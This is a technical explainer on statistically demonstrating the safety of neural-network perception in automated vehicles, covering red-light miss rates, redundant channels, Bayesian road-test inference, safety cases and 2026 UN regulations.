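Two networks with the same error rate per image can miss red lights at very different rates. One might miss the light in 1% of the images in every approach, scattered at random, and almost never miss a light altogether. Another might miss the light in every image of 1% of the approaches, so the car runs one red light in a hundred. To meet the limit, the network must miss the light in every image on fewer than one in 10 million approaches.

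The bound implies that the error rate on one randomly chosen image from each approach is at least as high as the probability of missing the light altogether, because the smallest of several probabilities is never larger than their average. If the engineers' 10,000 images were chosen this way, 0.012 would be a valid upper bound per approach. Vaicenavicius and colleagues add that the choice of image must not depend on what the sensors reported. Sampling only images in which the software had found a traffic light would violate this condition.

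Engineers with recordings of whole approaches can get a lower figure by counting an approach as a failure only if the network was wrong on every image from which the car could still have stopped. This count reflects any independence between the images without assuming it. If there were no failures in 10,000 approaches, the miss probability would be below 0.0003, which is 40 times lower than 0.012 but still 3,000 times above the limit.

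Combining images has the opposite effect on false alarms. If one wrong "red light" is enough to make the car brake, each additional image adds another chance of unnecessary braking. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 108,000 in an hour. To keep unnecessary braking below 10^−6 per hour, the network would need a false-alarm probability of about 10^−11 per image. Requiring several images in a row to agree makes false alarms rarer, but it also makes misses more likely.

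### Adding a second network or sensor

The same question of dependence arises when a second channel watches the light and the car stops if either one reports red. Gottschalk and colleagues show that if each channel misses with a small probability p, both miss with a probability of about

ρ · p + p²,

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). With p = 0.012, two independent channels would both miss 0.014% of lights. At a correlation of 0.6, they would both miss 0.73%, so the second channel would prevent only about 40% of the misses.

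Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of this size. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or CIFAR-10 photographs, and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. The correlation between errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Separate training data reduced it most, and different architectures hardly changed it. A special training objective could reduce the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Showing the networks a three-dimensional digit from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation further but did not make the errors independent.

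The table shows what two equally good channels would need to reach 10^−7 misses per approach. Each test has a permitted error of 2.5%, so that both results hold together at 95% confidence.

| Correlation between misses | Misses allowed per channel | Failure-free approaches per channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 × 10^−4 | 12,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10^−5 | 370,000 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 × 10^−7 | 22 million |

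The first two rows look feasible, but the engineers also have to show that the correlation is that low. At a correlation of 0.01, the second channel misses about 1% of the lights that the first one misses. Showing this takes about 300 lights that the first channel misses and the second detects every time. If the first channel misses one light in 100,000, collecting those 300 misses takes 30 million approaches. Gottschalk and colleagues also conclude, using a different argument, that proving a sufficiently low correlation requires about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

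Physical arguments can replace some of this data. Vaicenavicius and colleagues note that light affects a camera but should not change a laser scanner's signal, so the two sensors' remaining errors should be nearly independent once the weather and the scene are fixed. This helps more with obstacles than with traffic lights, because a laser scanner can't detect which lamp is lit. A second channel for red lights would have to be another camera, which is exposed to the same sunlight, or a radio signal from the junction.

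### Several triggers, behaviours and events

Putze and colleagues raise three objections to the first annex formula. The first is that its probabilities leave out conditions. For example, P(S|C) should be the probability of a severe outcome given the loss of control, the situation and the hazardous behaviour together. Low sun often coincides with the evening rush hour, so a traffic light missed because of low sun is more likely to have cross traffic behind it than an average missed light.

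They also object that the formula covers one hazardous behaviour in one kind of situation, although several can lead to the same harm. Finally, the annex takes the three conditional probabilities from field data, as if they did not depend on the system. A car that mostly takes main roads meets more cross traffic than one that avoids them, so figures from earlier vehicles may not apply.

Their replacement adds up every combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H:

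P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B|T) · P(E|B,T) · P(H|E,B,T).

An invented example for the junction shows why the sum matters. The trigger column gives rates per hour, so the last column does too.

| Trigger and behaviour | Triggers per hour | P(B given T) | P(E given B, T) | P(H given E, B, T) | Serious injuries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light in clear view, missed | 9.5 | 10^−8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 × 10^−9 |
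| Red light against low sun, missed | 0.5 | 10^−6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 × 10^−9 |
| Red shop sign, car brakes hard | 2 | 10^−5 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 6 × 10^−9 |
| Total | | | | | 12 × 10^−9 |

Every row is below the accepted 10^−8 injuries per hour, and the two kinds of miss together stay below 10^−6 per hour, but the rows add up to more than the accepted injury rate. A manufacturer who checked each row separately against the whole limit would approve a car that exceeds it.

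The sum is an upper bound, because it counts an injury twice if two combinations lead to it. A more serious limitation is the assumption that harm arises only from combinations the engineers have identified. This leaves out the unknown scenarios of clause 11, which need a separate bound, for example from a random sample of driving. Putze and colleagues also stress that every probability in the sum depends on the system, so each one needs its own validation or a reason why validation is unnecessary.

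### From classifier error to hazard rate on a freight train

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) derive an hourly rate from a classifier's error. They study a driverless freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h and has to detect obstacles on the track with cameras. They take 10^−7 missed obstacles per hour as the tolerable rate.

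Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. Three such modules work side by side, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. The calculation then takes four steps:

1. Each channel misses an obstacle with a probability of 0.04.
2. Both channels of a module miss it with a probability of 0.04² = 0.0016.
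3. All three modules miss it with a probability of 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10^−9.
4. The train meets two obstacles or stretches of degraded images a day, or 0.083 per hour, which gives 3.4 × 10^−10 misses per hour.

This calculation uses the annex's trigger split, and its result is almost 300 times below the limit. The paper gives a rate of 6 × 10^−5 per hour for a single module, but the same multiplication gives 1.3 × 10^−4. The error doesn't affect the final figure.

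The 0.04 is an assumption based on published error rates, which the researchers say do not go below 0.02. They propose a statistical test to measure the error rate, and *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning et al., 2023) adds an upper confidence limit. The test divides all images that the network classifies as obstacles into classes, based on the network's internal structure, and draws random obstacle images until every class has appeared. If the network overlooked another kind of obstacle, a long enough run would probably include one. But an image that fits none of the classes is an obstacle that the network misses, so ruling out an overlooked kind that appears with probability p still takes at least about 3/p images.

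The result depends far more on independence than on the 0.04. Gleirscher and colleagues propose checking independence by finding the pixels that mattered most for each channel's decision and testing whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent. This test gives indirect evidence about the channels' errors, because two channels can use different parts of an obstacle and still both miss it at dusk. Gottschalk and colleagues tested the errors directly and rejected independence for every pair of networks.

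If the two channels in each module had a correlation of 0.6, and the three modules were still independent, a module would miss 2.5% of obstacles. The train would then miss 1.2 × 10^−6 obstacles per hour, 12 times the limit. Dependence between the modules would be worse. A kind of obstacle that all six channels miss would reach the limit by itself if it made up one in 830,000 encounters. At two encounters a day, a single train would meet it about once in 1,100 years.

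## Combining verification results with road testing

The limit of 10^−7 missed red lights per approach led to a test of 30 million failure-free approaches. That figure does not account for anything the engineers learned before the test, including their proofs, but a Bayesian analysis can. The assessor describes their beliefs about the unknown failure rate with a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it as test results come in. A verification result that is too weak to give a risk figure could still shorten the test if it justified a stronger prior.

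"Confidence" has a different meaning here: the assessor's probability, given the test results, that this particular system meets the limit.

A complete prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details the assessor had to make up. Two priors meant to express ignorance illustrate this. As Betschinske and colleagues note, a flat prior reproduces the failure-free distance in ISO 21448, about 3/p for a limit p. Jeffreys' prior, which puts more weight near zero, requires only about 1.9/p. Switching from the flat prior to Jeffreys' reduces the required driving by more than a third without any new evidence about the car.

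### The worst prior that fits a limited belief

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks the assessor for much less. Bishop, Littlewood, Povyakalo and others introduced it in 2011 for conventional safety-critical software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended it to tests with failures and applied it to automated vehicles. The assessor makes two statements about the failure rate X:

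P(X ≤ ε) = θ, and X is certainly no lower than some floor.

Here ε is the engineering goal and θ is the assessor's confidence, before the road test, that the car meets it. The floor accounts for failures that no software can prevent, such as a burst tyre. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim X ≤ p.

The theorem says that for any limit p above ε, this worst prior has only two possible failure rates. One is a value a between the floor and ε, with probability θ. The other is a value b at or just above p, or higher, with probability 1 − θ. After k failures in n miles, the confidence in the claim is at least

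θ · L(a) / (θ · L(a) + (1 − θ) · L(b)), where L(x) = x^k · (1 − x)^(n − k).

L(x) is the probability of the observed record if the true failure rate is x. The proof replaces any prior that fits the assessor's statements with one that has three possible failure rates and gives the same confidence. It then moves all the probability between ε and p to the rate above p, which lowers the confidence and leaves two possible rates.

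In a test without failures, a is ε and b is p. A car that is barely over the limit is the hardest bad car to expose, because a much worse one would probably have failed during the test. The odds that the car meets the limit start at θ to 1 − θ, and n failure-free miles multiply them by about e^((p − ε)n). Since 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, the test needs

n ≈ ln(19 · (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

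Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the red-light network misses fewer than one light in 100 million, ten times better than the limit of 10^−7. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to grow by a factor of 2.1, which takes 0.75 / (9 × 10^−8) = 8.3 million failure-free approaches. Other levels of prior confidence give very different results:

| Confidence before the test that the rate is below 10^−8 | Failure-free approaches needed |
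|---|---|
| No prior (zero-failure rule) | 30 million |
| 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 95% or more | none |

The prior shortens this test only if θ is above about 56% and the goal is well below the limit. With 90% confidence in a rate of 9 × 10^−8, the test would take 75 million approaches. No amount of failure-free driving can support a limit below ε, because the assessor has not specified how far below ε the rate might be.

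### Mileage figures for automated cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality.

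Zhao, Salako and colleagues use the same limit for a car designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets this goal, CBI requires 69 million fatality-free miles, compared with 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make the amount of testing feasible if confidence is already relatively high. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the 90% confidence on simple backup systems that can bring the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. It does not come from neural network proofs.

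A fatality during the test reverses the advantage. The worst prior then moves *a* down to the floor, which is 10^−15 per mile in the example, because a fatality would be almost impossible for such a safe car. By the theorem's formula, the assessor with 90% prior confidence would need about 1.6 billion miles in total after one fatality, while the ordinary binomial bound would need 435 million. Raising the floor to 10^−12 reduces the 1.6 billion to about 0.9 billion.

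*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that it also matters whether the test record distinguishes misses from false alarms. Under the worst-case prior, a good network may make only false alarms, so one recorded miss is strong evidence that the network is bad. Unless the assessor can state a minimum rate for each kind of error, confidence falls to zero and no further driving restores it. With a minimum of 10^−15 for each, a single failure after about 900 billion correct classifications requires about 10 trillion more, roughly 1,000 times as many as in a calculation that ignores the kind of failure. If the logs do not record the kind, engineers can calculate the confidence for every possible split between misses and false alarms and use the lowest result.

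These calculations also assume that miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lets the assessor doubt this. In Salako and Muhammad's version, if the assessor has any such doubt, confidence first rises with failure-free operation but eventually falls towards zero. The worst case is a car whose failures come in clusters, such as one that fails only in snow and drives all summer without an incident.

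### Reusing evidence after a change

Test miles from one city can count towards a claim about another. Suppose the car has completed the 69 million miles in city A, and the assessor is confident to some degree that city B is no more dangerous. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate how many miles the car then needs in B:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Fatality-free miles needed in B |
|---|---|
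| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the requirement is higher than the 69 million miles needed in A, because the assessor has stated a belief about the engineering goal only for A. Very high mileage in A can even increase the requirement for B, because under the worst prior A is then exceptionally safe and the good record is due to A alone.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, avoid this by stating a belief about the goal for both domains. In their example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of further winter driving levels off. The published confidence levels seem slightly too high. With 200 summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the two-point prior gives 82.7% confidence, but the paper reports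 84.4%.

### From verified regions to a numerical belief

All of these calculations need values for ε and θ, and both are hard to derive from a set of certificates. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) illustrates one way with inputs on a line. A verifier proves the network stable in intervals around some of the points. If the network's answers in these intervals are correct, it can fail only outside them, so when all inputs are equally likely, ε is the share of the line that the intervals leave uncovered. The verifier might have a bug, or an interval might contain two true labels, and the assessor's doubt about such assumptions is 1 − θ. The researchers call quantifying this doubt an open challenge, and suggest using structured expert judgement and statistics on the reliability of verification tools.

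With norm balls around camera images, ε is almost exactly 1. Running the verifier on every new image gives a bound of about 1.4%, which is still 140,000 times the red-light limit. CBI cannot support a limit below ε, so a prior based on this figure would never justify the claim, however far the car drove. The engineers would have to use the zero-failure rule instead.

The recipe is more promising where proofs cover every physical state in the domain. The network can then fail only if an assumption is false, so ε is close to zero and θ is the assessor's confidence in the assumptions. If θ is 90%, the red-light test would take about 7.5 million approaches. But one assumption is that rendered images closely match real ones, and the measured gap between them makes 90% hard to defend.

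Dong and colleagues present their reliability model as a source of prior knowledge for this kind of road-test analysis. One could enter the upper bound from their cell-based estimate as ε and its confidence level as θ. For the Siemens example, that means 97.5% confidence in a failure probability below 0.49%. An assessor who wanted 95% confidence in a limit of 0.5% would then require no testing, even though the network got 1.8% of its test points wrong. CBI avoids adding assumptions that the assessor did not mean to make, but it does not correct a false stated belief. The estimated failure probabilities are also far above the limits for road vehicles, and the data behind them cannot be reused as test evidence.

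A track record would be a better basis for θ. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest estimating it from the fraction of similar systems, with similar proofs, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long operation. For the red-light network, engineers would need 300 million failure-free approaches to show that one earlier network had a miss rate below 10^−8. If 100,000 cars each meet ten red lights a day, this takes 300 days. To support a θ of 90% with 95% confidence, engineers would need such a record for 29 networks with comparable certificates, with no exceptions.

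Without such a record, the assessor has to rely on judgement. Salako and Muhammad suggest formal procedures for questioning experts, which nuclear risk assessors have used, but say that the evidence may not determine a single correct value. They recommend recalculating the result for every defensible value. For the red-light network, the length of the test differs by a factor of two between values of 80% and 90%.

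Manufacturers can also release a car in stages, so that early claims need less evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a 2022 proposal by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini in which a manufacturer first claims only that the car will probably operate without failure for a limited period. Safe operation during that period supports a claim about a longer one. Starting with a small fleet limits the harm if the initial belief was wrong.

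### Ten ways to reduce field testing

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to reducing field tests in 2025. Three of them are the methods already applied to the red-light network: dividing the accepted rate of harm into factors, separating the trigger from the behaviour, and using redundant channels. The others are:

- accepting a lower confidence level
- sequential testing, which evaluates the data continuously
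- Bayesian statistics
- choosing routes with many difficult situations
- extreme value analysis, which estimates the rate of rare failures from near misses
- replaying recorded drives through new software
- scenario-based testing, in which engineers run selected traffic situations on a proving ground or in simulation

They rate each approach as positive, neutral or negative on four criteria: whether engineers can quantify the reduction, what threatens its validity, what is still missing before engineers can use it, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internals. They stress that these ratings are subjective.

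| Criterion | Bayesian statistics | Scenario-based testing |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifying the reduction | Positive | No direct conversion from scenarios to kilometres |
| Threats to validity | Negative to positive, depending on the reasons for the prior | Scenario descriptions are probably never complete |
| Missing links | Negative to positive, as there is no standard way to set a prior from earlier knowledge | No agreed thresholds for sufficient coverage |
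| Use without internal knowledge | Positive | Possible on a proving ground, but full simulation needs the system's software |

Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until a standard method for setting priors exists. This prior would give verification results no credit. CBI addresses part of their concern because the assessor no longer has to choose the shape of the prior, but the assessor must still justify ε and θ.

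Verification may have a more direct use in scenario-based testing. Engineers test selected parameter values, such as distances and speeds, and assume that the system behaves similarly between them. The review cites evidence that this assumption can fail. A proof over a whole range of parameters would remove the need for it, to the extent that the rendered images are accurate.

Several of the other approaches have important limits. Sequential testing can continue after a failure, whereas an ordinary test has to start again. But to be shorter than the shortest ordinary test at 99% confidence, a sequential test must have more than about a 92% chance of rejecting a car that meets a stricter target. Extreme value analysis has matched traffic statistics with much less driving, but its results depend heavily on how engineers measure the closeness of a near miss. Replaying recorded drives works for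 testing software changes, but a new camera or a different mounting position can invalidate the recordings.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten approaches can fully replace field testing. They expect scenario-based testing to become much more important, but engineers would still need data from real roads to find the relevant scenarios and check how well the tests cover them.

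## The safety argument an assessor would examine

The manufacturer of the red-light network may now have certificates, labelled test results, fleet statistics and a plan for road tests. An assessor has to judge whether together they show that the car is safe. Engineers usually set out the reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. If the claim concerns safety, they call the argument a safety case, which British nuclear regulation requires.

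### From the whole vehicle to one network

The template by Dong and colleagues consists of claims, arguments and evidence. An argument connects a claim to narrower claims, and a side-claim gives the reason why the narrower ones are enough. The template works downwards in six steps:

1. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe in a stated environment.
2. The next claim is that the system meets every safety requirement on a list. The side-claim is that the list is clear, complete and valid under an accepted principle such as ALARP.
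3. Hazard analysis produces the list. Engineers go through each flow of data between components and ask what would happen if a value arrived too late, were wrong or never arrived.
4. A fault tree connects each hazard to the component failures that could cause it, either alone or in combination.
5. Engineers work down the tree to give each component a limit. For a classifier, the claim is that its failure probability per input is below this limit at a stated confidence level.
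6. A reliability estimate supports that claim. Dong and colleagues use their cell method, and its assumptions become side-claims that need their own justification.

The fault tree can make the network's limit stricter. The red-light calculation assigned the network the whole allowance of 10^−7 misses per approach. But a car can also run a red light because its planning software fails to act on a correct output from the network or its brakes respond late. If these causes account for half the allowance, the network's limit falls to 5 × 10^−8, and the zero-failure rule requires 60 million approaches instead of 30 million.

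For an object detector, the template has separate claims for classifying an object, locating it, detecting it in time and tracking it. Dong and colleagues develop only the classification claim. They count one input per object, the image in which it first becomes large enough to detect, so they can treat the inputs as independent. Like sampling one image per approach, this is a cautious choice for red lights, but it doesn't cover a light that the network first recognises and then loses.

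### The underwater-vehicle study

Dong and colleagues applied the template to their simulated underwater vehicle, which inspects structures such as pipelines and then docks by itself. The vehicle must recognise every structure due for inspection, avoid collisions, keep a safe distance and dock reliably. One entry in the hazard analysis concerns the data that the object detector passes to the path planner. If the detector misclassifies an object, the vehicle may steer erratically, come too close to a structure or hit it. The countermeasures include using acoustic guidance, keeping a larger distance when the detector is uncertain, and requiring a minimum reliability for the classifier. The fault tree shows how the misclassification could lead, through a chain of events, to the loss of a safe distance.

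The researchers set no numerical target. They suggest using the performance of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but warn that data on their performance may be lacking. They publish the estimated failure probability only as curves on a graph. The study therefore demonstrates the steps of the argument but does not make the comparison that would decide whether the vehicle passes.

It also shows that a component's figure can improve while a system requirement suffers. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability, but the detector's average precision for the docking cage fell from 0.91 to 0.71, and reliable docking is one of the four requirements.

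For two standard image collections, Dong and colleagues do give numbers:

| Network | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, robust training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, robust training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

An assessor would have good reason to question these estimates. Both MNIST estimates are below the error rate on test images, by factors of about 50 and 120. On CIFAR-10, robust training reduced the estimate by two-thirds but nearly doubled the test error. If the test images represent the conditions of operation, the test error is the better guide, as in the two-dimensional examples.

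No formal proof contributed to these figures. For each of the four networks, the researchers ran a verifier on a region of the same size around a selected test image, and it proved none of the regions stable. Sampling estimated the failure probability at below 10^−18 in three of these regions and at 42% in the fourth, which was for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

### The premises an assessor has to accept

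*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which Dong and colleagues build on, includes templates for "argument defeaters", findings that would undermine an argument. The table applies this idea to a claim that uses certificates to bound the rate of harm from the red-light network.

| Premise | Evidence that could support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The proofs apply to the network in the car | Proofs that a separate program has checked, identical weights, an analysis of rounding | A different answer from the car's computer inside a verified region, or retraining after the proof |
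| The certified answers are correct | Independent labels for a random sample of certified images | More wrong answers than the argument allows |
| The verified regions cover the stated share of inputs | A count on fresh images, taken after the engineers have fixed the regions | A much lower share among images from the road |
| The test images follow the input distribution | Random samples from the fleet, with a record of how often each condition occurs | A new camera, a new region or more night driving |
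| Failures are as independent as the calculation assumes | Whole approaches as trials, and measured joint failures of separate channels | Errors that persist through an approach, or two channels that miss the same lights |
| The conversion from misses to injuries is right | Traffic and accident data for this car in each condition | More cross traffic at missed lights than at other lights |
| The hazard list and fault tree are complete | Independent review and reports from the field | An incident that fits no branch of the tree |

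The statistical confidence level doesn't include doubts about these premises. If an assessor is 95% sure of each one, the probability that at least one is false could be as high as 35%, however many images the engineers have tested. If the assessor is only 65% confident before the road test that the miss rate is below 10^−8, conservative Bayesian inference reduces the number of failure-free approaches required from 30 million to about 26 million.

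Some findings that would defeat the safety argument are easy to check for. For pixel-based norm balls, counting how many fresh images fall inside the certified balls would probably refute the coverage premise within a day. Other findings, such as a change in the input distribution, appear only once the system is in service. Dong and colleagues therefore favour assurance cases that engineers update during operation.

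### A public limit and a pass-or-fail test

Levy and Perl want a much shorter argument. They object that the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, require developers to assess risk but don't give a number for acceptable risk. They propose a two-stage certification procedure.

In the first stage, a public authority fixes the tolerable failure probability, δ, and the range of input changes under which the system must keep working, ε. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. In the second stage, the developer uses the sampling tools RoMA and gRoMA to compute an upper bound on the failure probability. The system passes only if this bound is at most δ. An outside body could repeat the test without seeing the network's weights, and the developer would have to repeat it after every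 material update.

In their emergency braking example, they divide the limit of δ = 10^−9 per operating hour, which comes from aviation, among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise:

ω₁ · P(failure under glare) + ω₂ · P(failure with scratches) + ω₃ · P(failure under noise) ≤ δ.

Each weight ω is the estimated frequency of the condition. Noise is always present, so its weight is 1. The paper gives no values for the other two weights, so the ones used here are invented for illustration. If glare occurs 2% of the time, scratches occur 0.1% of the time and each condition gets a third of the budget, the tolerable failure probability is 1.7 × 10^−8 under glare, 3.3 × 10^−7 with scratches and 3.3 × 10^−10 under noise.

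Without measurements, the example doesn't show that any braking system could pass. The calculation's units also don't match. The target is per hour, but RoMA estimates a probability per altered image, and the formula doesn't include how many pedestrians or images the car encounters in an hour.

Even without this gap, the target would be unattainable, because Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10^18 images to give a bound this low.

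Fixing ε also leaves the input distribution unspecified. The authority would specify how much glare to add to an image, but the result also depends on which pedestrians, streets and distances appear in the images. A developer could choose easy images and still comply with the published δ and ε.

Levy and Perl acknowledge several limits themselves:

- RoMA and gRoMA are academic tools that industry has not adopted.
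- A badly chosen ε would produce a certificate that doesn't reflect the real hazards.
- The certificate doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs and becomes invalid if operating conditions change materially.
- The method may reject systems that are safe enough, because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative.
- If no nearby choice of ε gives normally distributed scores, the fallback is exhaustive checking, which is infeasible for large networks.

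They say that a full validation would require a real deployed system, an independently set limit and repeated certification across software updates.

### Partial verification in a qualitative argument

A manufacturer can use proofs to support particular statements in the safety case without converting them into a failure probability. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance by Grese and Pasareanu on the University of York's website, describes several such uses. A proof can rule out one specified error, such as classifying a driver's fast reaction as slow. Counterexamples help engineers understand and retrain a network. During operation, a safety controller can place more confidence in an answer when the input lies inside a verified region.

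Such guards are practical when a few measurements describe the situation, but one for the red-light network would reject nearly every camera image.

Ruling out specified errors is more useful for cameras. If a network distinguishes red, amber, green and unlit signals, engineers could try to prove that small changes to the image never change its answer from red to green, while allowing a change from red to amber. The safety case would cite these proofs as evidence against one cause of failure, sensor noise, and take the overall miss rate from labelled images and road tests. Poor coverage would not affect that rate.

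Levy and Perl object to qualitative evidence because documents about a developer's process contain no claim that a test could refute. The objection has force. In the red-light example, the verifier certified 81% of the correct answers, and a qualitative argument gives an assessor no rule for deciding whether that is enough. A manufacturer could also present many proofs to distract from a high error rate.

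For camera networks, the qualitative use is still easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on the coverage premises that fail for norm balls. It is also compatible with a public limit. An authority could set the tolerable rate of missed red lights, as Levy and Perl want, and let manufacturers show that they meet it with any valid statistical test. Proofs over physical parameters could contribute to the estimate of that rate if engineers could bound the difference between rendered and real images.

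### What standards and regulators ask for

Current standards allow both uses. BSI's *Road vehicles*, the British edition of ISO/PAS 8800, describes safety-related properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through the example of an object detector and includes a step for verifying the AI component. ISO/IEC 24029-2 addresses proofs more specifically, with a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no pass-or-fail limit on performance.

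The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They do this through a safety case, which an authority or designated assessor reviews, according to a law firm's summary of the drafts (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The regulators also audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

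This differs from Levy and Perl's scheme. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle regulations. The human benchmark has no single agreed measure either. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK proposes that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the benchmark, and accepts that their approaches may differ.

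The rules are also still taking effect, and they come in two versions. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, such as Japan and the EU's members. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. The other is a template that countries such as the United States can turn into national law. The guidance on what evidence to provide is still a draft, which the forum may adopt in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

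It is unclear whether any assessment body has accepted or rejected a failure probability derived from neural network verification. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Levy and Perl report such a decision about their own figures. Levy and Perl say that no major jurisdiction has publicly fixed a tolerable failure probability for high-risk AI, so an assessor would have no official limit to compare such a figure with. EASA has commented that formal methods appear limited to local evaluations, but that comment is about the methods in general, not a particular figure.
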